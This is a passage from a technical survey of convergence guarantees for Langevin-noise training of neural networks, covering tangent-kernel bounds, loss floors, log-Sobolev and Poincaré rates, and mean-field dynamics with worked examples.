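Banerjee and colleagues had shown that deep networks with the NTK parameterisation rarely start with a badly conditioned tangent kernel K, which is the event that matters here, but the failure probability in their result shrinks only like 1/m. Taking the 4,001st root would leave a bound too weak to be useful, so Tsipory and colleagues sharpen the result and extend it to other parameterisations.

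Write N = n/λ₁, and let s be the scale of the output layer. For m ≥ C N log N log n, they show that at the start

λ_min(K) ≥ c₀ s² m λ₁

with probability at least 1 − exp(−cm/(N log N)). The letters C and c, with or without subscripts, stand for constants that do not depend on the size of the problem. The change of measure divides the exponent by a multiple of β, so for κ = 1 the failure probability at time t is at most of order exp(−cm/(βN log N)). To make this small, m must exceed βN log N, which is the source of the theorem's width condition.

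The argument does not limit how far individual weights move. The kernel may also change, as long as its smallest eigenvalue rarely falls below the threshold.

### Four terms in the expected loss

Itô's formula gives the rate of change of the expected loss. With J the matrix of output gradients, so that K = JJᵀ, it reads

dE[L]/dt = −(1/n²)E[rᵀKr] + (1/(nβ))E[tr K] + (1/(nβ))E[Σᵢ rᵢΔfᵢ] − (1/(nβ))E[rᵀJV⁻¹w].

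The first term is the descent from noiseless training. Call the eigenvalue threshold Λ₀ = c₀s²mλ₁. Then

−(1/n²)E[rᵀKr] ≤ −(2Λ₀/n)E[L] + (2/n)E[L · max(0, Λ₀ − λ_min(K))].

The last expectation is nonzero only when the kernel falls below the threshold, and the change-of-measure inequality makes it exponentially small. The inequality also adds a factor of order β, because it involves a very high moment of the loss.

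The second term, diffusion, is always positive. Under the standard parameterisation with m at least d, the trace of K is of order nm, so diffusion adds about m/β to the rate of change of the expected loss, while descent reduces the loss at a rate of order λ₁mE[L]/n. The two balance at a loss of order n/(λ₁β). The same balance sets the floor in the linear model, where it is exactly n/(2β).

The third term involves the Laplacian Δfᵢ, the curvature of the network's own output. A model that is linear in its weights has none. With one hidden layer,

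Δf(x) = s₂ s₁² ‖x‖² Σⱼ uⱼ φ″(s₁θⱼ·x).

The output weights contribute nothing to Δf, since f is linear in them. Under the standard parameterisation, Δf is about d times a random number of order one at the start, whereas the kernel is of order m, so this term is minor in a very wide network. In a deeper network, however, the second hidden layer receives m inputs of order one instead of the d-dimensional input. The squared length ‖x‖² is then of order m, and the curvature grows at the same rate as the kernel.

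The fourth term comes from weight decay, which pulls the outputs away from the labels. When the loss is large, weight decay can also reduce it, but the proof discards this benefit because it disappears at small losses.

The third and fourth terms both contain the residuals, so they scale with the square root of the loss. An elementary inequality bounds each by a fraction of the descent term plus a constant. Adding the constants to the diffusion term and applying Grönwall's inequality gives the final bound.

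### The theorem and its floors

Let κ₊ = max(1, κ) and A = s₁²d/(s₂²m). If

β ≥ CN and m ≥ Cκ₊²βN log N log(κ₊⁴β),

then a network with one hidden layer satisfies, for every t ≥ 0,

E[L(wₜ)] ≤ L∞ + (E[L(w₀)] − L∞) exp(−c₁s₂²λ₁mt/n).

Up to a constant factor, the floor L∞ is the sum of four parts:

| Source | Part of the floor |
|---|---|
| Kernel below its threshold | (1 + κ₊⁴β) exp(−c₂m/(κ₊²βN log N)) |
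| Diffusion | (N/β)(1 + κ²A) |
| Laplacian | (N²/β)κ²κ₊²A² |
| Weight decay | (N²/β²)(κ⁻⁴ + A²) |

In the detailed proof, weight decay also contributes a part with the same form as the Laplacian's. The average in the theorem is over both the starting weights and the noise.

The decay exponent does not contain β, so lowering the noise does not slow the guaranteed convergence. The theorem has the same form for networks with several hidden layers of equal width, but with a larger floor. Treating λ₁ as a constant and assuming d is at most of order n^(3/2), Tsipory and colleagues obtain the following requirements for a target loss ε below 1. Each floor also contains the exponentially small kernel part, and the widths omit logarithms.

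| Network | Floor | Inverse temperature | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one hidden layer | n/β | β ≥ n/ε | m ≥ βn, so n²/ε |
| Standard, deep | n²/β | β ≥ n²/ε | m ≥ βn, so n³/ε |
| NTK, one hidden layer or deep | n²/β | β ≥ n²/ε | m ≥ βn, so n³/ε |

For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, the shallow standard network needs β of order 100,000 and about 10⁸ neurons. Logarithmic factors multiply this width by about 80, not counting constants. The deep network needs β of order 10⁸ and 10¹¹ neurons per layer. Both requirements exceed the n^(5/3) and n² neurons that the best noiseless theorems require. Tsipory and colleagues think their requirement for deep networks can be lowered, but they consider the gap for shallow networks intrinsic to their method.

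The floor is an upper bound with no matching lower bound, but it cannot be zero at finite β because the limiting Gibbs distribution gives positive probability to weights with positive loss.

### More noise protects the kernel but raises the floor

The theorem bounds β from both sides. As β grows, the diffusion part falls, which favours little noise, but the kernel part rises because the change of measure takes a higher root and loses more of the initial guarantee. At a fixed width, the largest permitted β is about m/n, up to logarithms. The lowest floor the theorem can guarantee is then of order n²/m for a shallow standard network and n³/m for a deep one.

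A network can keep its kernel well conditioned without noise. The theorem stops applying as β goes to infinity, but classical proofs cover noiseless training by showing that the weights stay near their starting values. Neither argument covers a range of weak noise in which the weights eventually move too far for the classical proofs but the second-law bound is too loose to help.

In Chen and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, more noise worsens both the floor and the bound on the KL divergence. Their proof uses the free energy only after the network has fitted the data, whereas Tsipory and colleagues use the second law from the start of training. As a result, Tsipory and colleagues' KL bound is of order β instead of tiny, but it is sufficient because their kernel estimate fails with exponentially small probability.

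The finite-width proof is also less sensitive to a mismatch between weight decay and initialisation. A mismatch adds the divergence between the starting Gaussian and the one that weight decay and noise would maintain without data. The proof can tolerate a total divergence of order β. If the variances differ by a small fraction x, the KL divergence is about x²/4 per weight. Using this estimate and ignoring constants, with 12 million weights and β = 1,000, the variances must agree to within about 2%, compared with 0.008% in the infinite-width example.

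### Why β must grow at least like n

Tsipory and colleagues argue that no theorem of this generality could work with β growing more slowly than n. Their reason is that the theorem allows random labels. Harel and colleagues combine their KL bound with a standard result of learning theory and show that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

(test error) − (training error) ≤ √((βE[L(w₀)] + log(1/δ))/(2n)),

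where both errors are averages over the noise at any fixed time. If β grows more slowly than n, the right-hand side goes to zero. A small training error would then imply a small test error. When coin flips determine the labels, however, every classifier has a test error of one half.

The argument also gives a number. Suppose that the labels are ±1 and that the training error is at most 1/4. The gap is then at least 1/4, which requires

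βE[L(w₀)] ≥ n/8 − log(1/δ).

For n = 1,000, an initial loss of 1 and δ = 0.01, β must be at least about 120. Below that value, the training error exceeds 1/4 with 99% probability over the data, regardless of width or training time. The expected training loss then exceeds 1/8, because every misclassified example has a residual of at least 1.

One can also understand the limit in terms of information. To reproduce n coin flips, the weights must contain information proportional to n, but the KL bound limits this information to βE[L(w₀)].

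The argument does not explain the requirement β ≥ n²/ε for deep networks, so the extra factor of n may be an artifact of the proof. It also relies on the labels being arbitrary, so a theorem that assumed some structure in them might allow stronger noise.

Networks can still learn when the noise has β proportional to n. Harel and colleagues trained over-parameterised networks on small two-class versions of image data sets such as MNIST, and on a parity problem. For some β of this order, the training error plus the guaranteed gap stayed below one half, the error rate of guessing. They also consider the floor useful because, when a problem cannot be learned, the noise keeps the training error from being misleadingly low.

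### The floor in per-neuron units

Comparing the two theorems requires expressing them in the same units. The two-layer network f = (α/m) Σⱼ uⱼ h(θⱼ, x) from the infinite-width analysis corresponds to s₂ = α/m, κ = α/√m and A = m/α². The NTK parameterisation is the case α = √m. In this case all weights have constant variance, so the conversion β = m/τ applies, which it does not under the standard parameterisation.

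Substitution gives the parts of the floor for 1 ≤ α ≤ √m, with λ₁ and all other constants left out:

| Part | With β | With τ |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel below its threshold | β exp(−cm/(βn log n)) | (m/τ) exp(−cτ/(n log n)) |
| Diffusion | n/β | nτ/m |
| Laplacian | n²m/(βα²) | n²τ/α² |
| Weight decay | n²m²/(β²α⁴) | n²τ²/α⁴ |

In the kernel part, the width has disappeared from the exponent. The condition m ≥ Cβn log n log β becomes

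τ ≥ C n log n log(m/τ).

The theorem therefore requires a per-neuron temperature of at least order n, and slightly more as the network widens. For any fixed τ, the condition eventually fails as m grows. Tsipory and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the infinite-width theorem when m goes to infinity, but their conditions allow that limit only if τ also grows. In their comparison, they also equate Chen and colleagues' noise coefficient with 1/β, but in the limiting equation it corresponds to m/β.

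At α = √m, the data act on each neuron with a force that grows with the width, so the network can fit the data before the noise replaces the weights, even at a temperature of order n. On the per-neuron time scale, fitting takes a time of order n/m, while the noise takes a time of order 1/τ to replace the weights, which is longer by a factor of β/n. This factor is 100,000 for 1,000 examples and a target of 0.01 under the NTK parameterisation.

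### The diffusion term that infinite width lacks

The conversion also shows why Chen and colleagues' floor has no counterpart to n/β. Since K = (α²/m)H, moving to the per-neuron clock multiplies the whole equation for the loss by m. The descent and diffusion terms become

−(α²/n²)E[rᵀHr] and (α²τ/(nm))E[tr H].

Only diffusion keeps a factor of 1/m. If H stays constant and all its eigenvalues equal h, the descent is (2α²h/n)E[L] and the diffusion is α²τh/m. They balance at

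E[L] = nτ/(2m).

This is the linear model's n/(2β) in other units. It goes to zero as the network widens at fixed τ.

Each neuron receives independent noise, and the output is an average over m neurons, so the variance of the output's random fluctuations falls as 1/m. Averaging does not reduce the systematic shifts from weight decay and smoothing, which affect all neurons alike.

The infinite-width floor can therefore be far too low for a real network. In the earlier example with α = 7.1 × 10⁷ and τ = 0.1, the refined floor at infinite width was 5 × 10⁻²¹. A network with α = √m and 40 examples would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ neurons, and its fluctuations alone would contribute a loss of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Both losses are negligible in practice, but the fluctuations, which the infinite-width equation omits, contribute about 80,000 times as much loss as the refined floor.

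The weight-decay part, n²τ²/α⁴, survives at infinite width. It has the same form as the shift in the linear model and as the refinement of Chen and colleagues' floor. The Laplacian part also survives, but only in proportion to τ/α², not to τ²/α² as in their theorem. The difference arises because the change of measure allows the typical size of the Laplacian to grow by a factor of order √β during training.

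### Why the method fails under mean-field scaling

At α = 1 the weight-decay part becomes n²τ², which is small only if τ is well below 1/n. The kernel part requires τ above n, so no temperature satisfies both conditions. Tsipory and colleagues describe this conflict in whole-network terms, where the first condition is β ≥ nm and the second is m ≥ βn.

A sharper estimate of the weight-decay term would not remove the obstacle, because a mean-field network learns almost nothing when τ is above n. In the toy network of single-number neurons, for example, the output settles at y/(1 + τ), which is less than 1/n of the label y.

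The table also shows how large α must be. When τ is of order n, the Laplacian part is n³/α², so α must exceed about n^(3/2)/√ε. The theorem therefore covers some scalings below the kernel choice α = √m, but none near α = 1.

Tsipory and colleagues suspect that their approach has a fundamental limit. They use their inequality to show that favourable properties of the random initialization persist through training, but a mean-field network has to create features that depend on the labels. An argument that allows arbitrary labels and does not track the features is poorly suited to showing that useful features appear.

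### Experiments with ten images

To test the theory, Tsipory and colleagues trained a tanh network with one hidden layer of 160,000 neurons and ten outputs on ten 64-pixel images of handwritten digits. The width met the theorem's condition up to constants. They used the standard parameterisation, a step size of 0.00001 and β = 10n, 50n, 100n and ∞, with five random seeds for each β. The experiments took 20 hours on five graphics processors, mostly to compute and store the Jacobian J, which had about 10⁸ entries.

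The loss plateaued at heights proportional to 1/β. If the loss sums over the ten outputs, which gives 100 residuals, the linear model predicts plateaus of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The experiment does not test how the floor depends on the number of examples, because all runs used n = 10, where 10n and n² are both 100.

The paper also tracks the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of hidden-layer features. This matrix is the output layer's contribution to the kernel, so if its smallest eigenvalue is positive, the whole kernel is positive definite. That eigenvalue stayed away from zero in every run, including those without noise, and depended mainly on the sample of images. For weak or absent noise, the paper attributes this to the weights staying near their initial values.

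The Jacobian turned substantially away from its initial direction in the noisy runs. Tsipory and colleagues take this as evidence that training leaves the lazy regime. It rules out a frozen Jacobian but does not by itself show that the network learned useful features. At β = 10n, noise and weight decay alone would replace the output weights within about 60 updates and the hidden weights within roughly 100,000. The Jacobian would then drift even if the network learned nothing from the data, while the distribution of its features stayed the same.

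In a second, more informative comparison, the network and its linearisation around the starting weights were trained with identical noise. The two weight vectors remained almost parallel, with a cosine distance of about one millionth. But most of the 12 million weight directions barely affect the 100 outputs, so shared noise would keep the vectors close in any case. With strong enough noise, the network reached a lower loss than the linear model, so the linear approximation does not fully describe noisy training.

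They repeated the main experiment with three hidden layers of 10,000 neurons each, a width that matches the condition for shallow networks only if its logarithmic factors are ignored. The Jacobian drifted much faster, which could be due to the greater depth, the smaller width or both. The loss again levelled off, at lower values for larger β. The theorem for deep networks, whose floor is of order n²/β, guarantees little at these noise levels.

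## Rates from log-Sobolev inequalities, and their cost at low noise

Langevin dynamics converges to the Gibbs distribution, and the results in this section derive an exponential rate of convergence from the shape of that distribution. Tsipory and colleagues instead derive their rate from the tangent kernel. The proofs in this section need no condition on the kernel, so the network's features may change freely, but the guaranteed rate can become extremely small when the noise is weak.

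### How a log-Sobolev inequality gives a rate

Let π be the Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(−βE), and let pₜ be the distribution of the weights at time t. Under Langevin dynamics,

d/dt KL(pₜ‖π) = −(1/β) ∫ ‖∇ log(pₜ/π)‖² pₜ dw.

The integral is the relative Fisher information. It vanishes only when pₜ = π, but it can be tiny while the KL divergence is still large. A log-Sobolev inequality excludes that case. The distribution π satisfies one with constant ρ > 0 if, for every distribution p,

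KL(p‖π) ≤ (1/2ρ) ∫ ‖∇ log(p/π)‖² p dw.

Inserting this into the previous equation and integrating gives

KL(pₜ‖π) ≤ exp(−2ρt/β) KL(p₀‖π).

Two standard criteria give the log-Sobolev constant. Bakry and Émery showed that if βE has curvature of at least ρ at every point and in every direction, then π satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant ρ. For the quadratic valley E = ½hθ², this gives ρ = βh and a rate of 2h, which matches the exact calculation and does not depend on the noise.

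Holley and Stroock's criterion covers non-convex energies. Multiplying a density by exp(−ψ) and renormalising it gives a density whose log-Sobolev constant is at least exp(−(sup ψ − inf ψ)) times the original.

When weight decay is matched to a standard Gaussian initialization, the network's Gibbs distribution is that Gaussian multiplied by exp(−βL). The Gaussian has ρ = 1, so if the training loss L lies between 0 and B for all weights, the criterion gives ρ ≥ exp(−βB) and a convergence rate of at least (2/β)exp(−βB). For B = 1 and β = 100, this lower bound is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

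### Barriers make low noise slow

The Holley–Stroock factor is a worst case, but an exponential slowdown is real when the energy has several valleys. It already appears in a weaker condition, the Poincaré inequality. This requires, for every smooth function g,

c Var_π(g) ≤ E_π‖∇g‖².

The largest possible c is the Poincaré constant, also called the spectral gap, and it is never smaller than ρ.

Suppose two valleys each hold a substantial share of the probability. Let g equal −1 in one valley and +1 in the other, changing only across the barrier between them. Then g has variance of order one, but its gradient is nonzero only on the barrier, where π has probability of order exp(−β × barrier height), so neither c nor ρ can exceed that order. The noise has to carry the weights over the barrier, and for a barrier of height 0.1, the time this takes contains a factor of about 22,000 at β = 100 and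 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 1,000.

Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, derived a rate for general non-convex losses from these inequalities. They assume that the gradient of each example's loss changes by at most M per unit distance and that the energy is dissipative:

w·∇E(w) ≥ c₀‖w‖² − b, with c₀ > 0.

Far from the origin, the gradient step then moves the weights back toward it. Weight decay enforces this condition. If the gradient of the data loss has norm at most G, adding the penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² gives c₀ = γ/2 and b = G²/(2γ).

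Under these assumptions the Gibbs distribution satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, and the KL divergence decays exponentially. But for a network with P weights, Raginsky and colleagues' general estimate of the inverse spectral gap grows like exp(β + P), up to constants and logarithms in the exponent. They call the estimate very conservative and ask for problems with a milder dependence on P. In the one example they give, a smoothed version of the loss, the bound does not depend on P but is still exponential in β. They note that this exponential dependence on β is unavoidable when there are multiple local minima and saddle points.

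The slow rate also weakens the theorem's guarantee for new data. With the general estimate, Raginsky and colleagues suggest letting β grow only like log n. The bound on excess error then falls like 1/log n, so going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 examples would halve it.

### A floor that counts every weight

The Gibbs distribution does not sit exactly at the minimum of the energy. For β ≥ 2/c₀, Raginsky and colleagues prove that

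E_π[E] − min E ≤ (P/2β) log((eM/c₀)(bβ/P + 1)).

The average energy equals (S − log Z)/β, where S is the entropy of π and Z is its normalising constant. Dissipativity limits the mean square of π to (b + P/β)/c₀, and the Gaussian has the largest entropy of any distribution with a given mean square, so S is bounded above. Under the smoothness assumption, the energy exceeds its minimum by at most ½M times the squared distance from the minimiser, so Z is at least a Gaussian integral. Substituting these two bounds into the formula for the average energy completes the proof.

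In a quadratic valley with equal curvature in all directions, b = 0 and M = c₀. The logarithm is then 1, and the bound equals the exact equipartition value, P/(2β).

For an over-parameterised network, this bound is far weaker than a floor of n/(2β). The network that Tsipory and colleagues trained had 12 million weights but only 100 residuals, from ten images with ten outputs each. At β = 1,000 the bound is at least 6,000, while the linear model predicts a training loss of 1/(2β) per residual, or 0.05 in total. The bound applies to the energy, which includes the weight-decay penalty as well as the data loss. The penalty alone averages about P/(2β) at this temperature, and the bound does not separate the small data loss from it.

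Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization*, analyse the discrete algorithm directly. Their bound consists of the same floor, an exponentially decaying term and a small error from the step size. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the average energy under π is of order P/ε divided by the spectral gap, whereas the earlier analysis implied P/ε⁴ divided by a similar gap.

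The gap is still exponentially small in P, because Xu and colleagues' formula for it contains a number between 0 and 1 raised to the power P. If that number were 0.9, this factor would be about 10⁻⁴⁶ for a network of 1,000 weights. The inverse temperature β appears in the printed formula only through a logarithm. That cannot be the full dependence, because at large β a run that starts in the wrong valley would converge more slowly than the logarithm allows. Xu and colleagues treat β as a constant throughout, so the number raised to the power P must itself depend on β.

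### Two-layer networks of any width

Kumar, Jha and Mukherjee (2025), in *Langevin Monte-Carlo Provably Learns Depth Two Neural Nets at Any Size*, apply this theory to networks with one trained hidden layer, fixed output weights a and a bounded smooth activation such as tanh. They place no condition on the width or the data. For squared loss, the penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² must have

γ > 2 C₁ C₂ B_x² ‖a‖²,

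where C₁ bounds the slope of the activation, C₂ is its Lipschitz constant and B_x bounds the length of the inputs. This threshold does not grow with the width if ‖a‖ stays fixed. Above it, the Gibbs distribution satisfies a Poincaré inequality, and the distribution of the discrete iterates converges to it in Rényi divergence. The floor is again (P/2β) times a logarithm.

The training time is inversely proportional to the Poincaré constant, which Kumar and colleagues do not bound. They call bounding it a very challenging open question and note that generic bounds are exponential in the number of weights. The theorem therefore removes the width condition of the kernel proofs but does not show that training takes a reasonable time.

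The threshold on γ comes from their method of proof. If the activation is bounded and the output weights are fixed, the data loss is bounded, so the Holley–Stroock criterion gives a log-Sobolev inequality for every positive γ. Their method is more useful for unbounded activations, where they report that it still gives exponential convergence in continuous time.

Their experiment shows both the floor and the effect of the penalty. They trained tanh networks on the target 2 sin(πx) for x between −½ and ½, with ‖a‖ = 2, which makes the threshold γ = 2. At β = 10,000, the training loss ended at 1.50 for width 16 and 1.56 for width 1,024.

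A rough calculation reproduces both values. Under so strong a penalty the weights are small, and the network computes nearly a straight line kx. The mean squared error plus the penalty is then

2 − 0.811k + 0.333k²,

with a minimum of 1.507 at k = 1.22. At that point the squared error alone is about 1.14, compared with 2 for a network that always outputs zero. Equipartition adds 1/(2β) per weight, which predicts a rise of 0.05 between the two widths. The measured rise was 0.06.

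Kumar and colleagues argue that the penalty does not dominate training, because adding noise to the labels changes the final loss. But the calculation suggests that the penalty prevents the network from fitting more than about half of the signal. The theorem does not cover their experiments below the threshold, where Langevin training and the optimiser AdamW again performed similarly.

### A Gibbs distribution that moves with the network

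All the finite-dimensional estimates get worse as the width m grows. In per-neuron units, β = m/τ and P = mD, so an exponent of order β + P becomes m(1/τ + D), but the floor P/(2β) becomes Dτ/2, which does not depend on m. Mean-field theory also removes m from the rate by applying the log-Sobolev inequality to the distribution of a single neuron.

Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat proved this independently in the same year. Let φ(w, x) be one neuron's contribution to the output at α = 1, and let the weight decay have a strength γ that may differ from τ. The free energy is

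F(p) = G(p) + τ ∫ p log p dw, where G(p) = L(p) + (γ/2) ∫ ‖w‖² p dw.

If γ = τ, it equals L(p) + τ KL(p‖p₀) up to a constant. Each neuron moves in the potential

V(w; p) = Ψ(w; p) + (γ/2)‖w‖², with Ψ(w; p) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ(p) φ(w, xᵢ).

This potential changes as the network learns, so no fixed Gibbs distribution attracts the neurons. The proofs use a moving one instead. The proximal Gibbs distribution of p is

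p̂ ∝ exp(−V(w; p)/τ).

The proximal Gibbs distribution is the distribution the neurons would settle into if the residuals stayed fixed at their current values. It equals the neurons' current distribution at the minimiser p* of the free energy.

The central lemma, which Chizat calls the entropy sandwich, compares the free energy with two KL divergences:

τ KL(p‖p*) ≤ F(p) − F(p*) ≤ τ KL(p‖p̂).

The proof uses only the convexity of G. Since V is the derivative of G with respect to p,

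G(p) − G(p*) ≤ ∫ V(w; p)(p − p*) dw.

Add τ∫p log p − τ∫p* log p* to both sides. By the definition of p̂, the right-hand side becomes τKL(p‖p̂) − τKL(p*‖p̂), which is at most τKL(p‖p̂). For the lower bound, use convexity at p* instead:

G(p) − G(p*) ≥ ∫ V(w; p*)(p − p*) dw.

Adding the same entropy terms turns the right-hand side into τKL(p‖p*), because p* is its own proximal Gibbs distribution.

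Now suppose that p̂ₜ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with the same constant ρ at every time. The free energy falls at the rate of the dissipation, which one can write as

I(pₜ) = τ² ∫ ‖∇ log(pₜ/p̂ₜ)‖² pₜ dw.

The log-Sobolev inequality bounds this below by 2ρτ²KL(pₜ‖p̂ₜ), and the sandwich bounds that below by 2τρ(F(pₜ) − F(p*)). This is exactly the inequality that the asymptotic theorems of 2018 and 2019 lacked. Integrating it gives

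F(pₜ) − F(p*) ≤ exp(−2τρt) (F(p₀) − F(p*)).

The lower half of the sandwich then makes KL(pₜ‖p*) decay at the same rate.

In the toy network where every neuron is a single number, the potential has curvature τ, so p̂ is a Gaussian of unit variance regardless of the residual, and ρ = 1. The theorem therefore gives a rate of 2τ at every positive temperature, whereas the 2019 bound for weakly interacting neurons applied only when τ > 1.

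Nitanda and colleagues also found a practical use for the upper bound in the sandwich. For a finite training set, τKL(p‖p̂) equals the duality gap, which is the difference between the free energy and the value of a companion maximisation problem. This gap can be estimated during training without knowing F(p*), and it bounds how far the network still is from its optimum. In a test with 1,000 neurons and 1,000 examples, the estimated values of the two problems came close together towards the end of training.

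### The guaranteed rate in numbers

The Holley–Stroock criterion makes ρ explicit. Weight decay alone gives a Gaussian with log-Sobolev constant γ/τ. If the network part of the potential, Ψ, stays between −K and K, dividing it by τ changes the exponent by at most 2K/τ from lowest to highest. Therefore

ρ ≥ (γ/τ) exp(−2K/τ), and the rate 2τρ is at least 2γ exp(−2K/τ).

If K = 1 and the penalty is 0.01‖w‖², the form Nitanda and colleagues use for weight decay, then γ = 0.02 and the guaranteed rate is 0.04 exp(−2/τ).

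| Temperature τ | Guaranteed rate | Time to cut the free-energy gap a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 2,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.0007 | 19,000 |
| 0.1 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |

A value of K = 1 is realistic for squared loss with labels ±1. If each neuron's contribution lies between −1 and 1, Chizat's general bound gives K = 2. But the log-Sobolev inequality needs to hold only for distributions whose free energy is no higher than at initialization. If the neurons start from the Gaussian that noise and weight decay would maintain without data, and the initial output is zero, the training loss never exceeds ½. The average absolute residual is then at most 1, so K = 1 suffices.

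These rates are lower bounds on the speed of convergence, so training may be much faster. Chizat acknowledges that the analysis does not capture the structure that lets even noiseless training converge in practice. In a numerical experiment that did not involve neural networks, Chizat used 50 particles to approximate a distribution of ten points on a two-dimensional torus. The objective fell exponentially to a plateau. At low temperatures, Chizat could not rule out that the plateau was a long-lived suboptimal state, which a barrier would produce.

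### The bias that entropy leaves in the training loss

The free energy converges to its minimum without a floor. The training loss does not converge to zero in general, because p* balances the loss against entropy. For squared loss one can make the connection exact. The loss is quadratic in p, so the lower half of the sandwich becomes an identity:

F(p) − F(p*) = (1/2n)‖f(p) − f(p*)‖² + τ KL(p‖p*).

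Here f(p) is the vector of outputs on the training examples. The triangle inequality then gives

√L(pₜ) ≤ √L(p*) + exp(−τρt) √(F(p₀) − F(p*)).

The upper bound on the training loss therefore decays exponentially to L(p*). The value of L(p*) depends on what one assumes about the solution.

A general bound follows from an argument in Chizat's paper. Take a minimiser of the penalised loss G, which may place all its neurons at a few points and so have infinite negative entropy, and blur it with a Gaussian of variance σ². If the gradient of V changes by at most S per unit distance, blurring raises G by at most ½SDσ², while the entropy becomes at least that of the Gaussian. Choosing σ² = τ/S and limiting the entropy of p* by its mean square s² per parameter gives

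G(p*) − min G ≤ (Dτ/2) log(eSs²/τ).

The constants in Chizat's proof are for one parameter per neuron, and the factor D generalizes them to D parameters per neuron. The leading term Dτ/2 is the finite-dimensional floor P/(2β) in per-neuron units. For D = 10, τ = 0.01 and S = s² = 1, the bound is 0.28.

The bias is smaller if a spread-out distribution can fit the data. Suppose the weight decay is proportional to τ, so that p₀ stays fixed as τ changes. If some distribution q fits every label and has KL divergence κ from p₀, then L(p*) ≤ τκ, by the comparison argument used for the asymptotic theorems.

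A further improvement holds if q has the form

q ∝ p₀ exp(Σᵢ aᵢ φ(w, xᵢ))

for some fixed numbers aᵢ. The implicit formula for p* has the same form with coefficients −rᵢ/(nτ), and a duality argument shows that this vector of coefficients is no longer than a = (a₁, …, aₙ). It follows that

L(p*) ≤ ½nτ²‖a‖².

The bias is then of order τ², like the systematic shift in Chen and colleagues' theorem. In the toy network, a = y and the exact loss, τ²y²/(2(1 + τ)²), is just below the bound. ‖a‖ may grow with the number of examples, so the bound is most informative for small or easily fitted data sets.

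Lowering the bias slows the guaranteed convergence. With the bound τκ, a target loss of ε requires τ = ε/κ, and the Holley–Stroock factor becomes exp(−2Kκ/ε). For K = 1, κ = 3 and ε = 0.01, this is exp(−600). The finite-width theorem of Tsipory and colleagues has no such factor, and its decay exponent does not depend on the noise. Gradually lowering the temperature can remove the bias, but only very slowly.

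### Trained output weights

To obtain log-Sobolev constants for neural networks, the theorems of Chizat and of Nitanda and colleagues require each neuron's contribution to be bounded and smooth in all its parameters. An ordinary neuron violates this condition because its contribution u h(θ, x) grows without limit in the output weight u. Zhang and colleagues criticised the assumption for this reason, arguing that it forces one to fix the output layer and choose a bounded activation. Chizat had listed the same limitation.

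Zhang and colleagues restore the log-Sobolev inequality by changing the penalty. The curvature of u h(θ, x) can be negative by an amount proportional to |u|, but the ordinary penalty ½γ‖w‖² adds the same positive curvature everywhere. A penalty proportional to ‖w‖⁴ adds more curvature at larger weights, so the potential is strongly convex outside some ball, and the Holley–Stroock criterion handles the region inside it. A second theorem requires only that the penalty grow cubically, as a sum of ‖w‖² and ‖w‖³ terms does.

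In both theorems, the free energy converges exponentially when all weights are trained, even if the activation grows linearly, as a smoothed ReLU does. The penalty can be arbitrarily weak. However, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output must be bounded, which holds for the logistic loss but not for squared loss. The log-Sobolev estimate for the quartic penalty still contains an exponential in 1/τ.

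Zhang and colleagues left ordinary weight decay as an open question. For bounded features, a direct calculation, which does not come from their paper, suggests that it is enough. Write H(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ h(θ, xᵢ) and complete the square in u:

V = (γ/2)(u + H(θ)/γ)² + (γ/2)‖θ‖² − H(θ)²/(2γ).

Under p̂, the variable v = u + H(θ)/γ is therefore Gaussian and independent of θ. If h and its gradient are at most G in size and the average absolute residual is at most R, the distribution of θ is a Gaussian times a bounded factor, and the Holley–Stroock criterion applies. Returning from v to u stretches distances by at most 1 + RG/γ, which costs the square of this factor. The result is

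ρ ≥ (γ/τ) exp(−R²G²/(2γτ)) / (1 + RG/γ)².

Because the free energy never increases, R stays bounded under squared loss. With γ = τ and R = G = 1, the guaranteed rate 2τρ is 0.3 at τ = 1 but only 3 × 10⁻²⁵ at τ = 0.1. The exponent now contains 1/τ² because the output weights can become large when weight decay is weak.

Activations that grow linearly need a stronger penalty. If |H(θ)| grows like k‖θ‖ in some direction with k > γ, then choosing u with the same size as ‖θ‖ and the opposite sign to H sends the potential to minus infinity, and p̂ does not exist. Faster-growing penalties prevent this. Strong quadratic decay can too, and Chizat's extension to the unbounded feature (θ·x)² requires it.

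### Faster rates near the limit

A log-Sobolev inequality has to hold even for distributions far from equilibrium, but a weaker inequality is enough near equilibrium. If p = (1 + εg)π for a small ε and a function g with average zero, the KL divergence is approximately ½ε²Var_π(g), and the relative Fisher information is approximately ε²E_π‖∇g‖². The log-Sobolev inequality then reduces to the Poincaré inequality. The two constants can differ greatly. For example, the density proportional to exp(−|x|) has Poincaré constant ¼ but satisfies no log-Sobolev inequality.

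Wang and Chizat (2026), in *Local convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, prove the corresponding rate for networks. If L is convex in p and sufficiently smooth, p* has Poincaré constant c, and training starts close enough to p*, then the chi-squared divergence from p* decays exponentially at a rate of at least 2τc. Closeness is measured by the same divergence, so a starting distribution concentrated at a few points does not qualify.

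For a loss that is linear in p, the neurons do not interact, and the rate 2τc is exact. When the loss is quadratic in p, as squared loss is, Wang and Chizat also give explicit estimates for how close the start must be. They also relax the convexity assumption, requiring only that L plus τ₀ times the negative entropy be convex for some τ₀ < τ, but the rate then falls to 2(τ − τ₀)c. Under further qualitative conditions, the same local analysis determines the long-run convergence rate of the free energy and the KL divergence.

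The Poincaré constant of p* can be much better than the worst case over all training. Suppose again that weight decay matches the noise and that a distribution q ∝ p₀ exp(Σᵢ aᵢφ(w, xᵢ)) fits the labels, now with contributions bounded by G. The network part of the potential at p*, divided by τ, is then at most G√n‖a‖. The Holley–Stroock criterion gives

c ≥ exp(−2G√n‖a‖).

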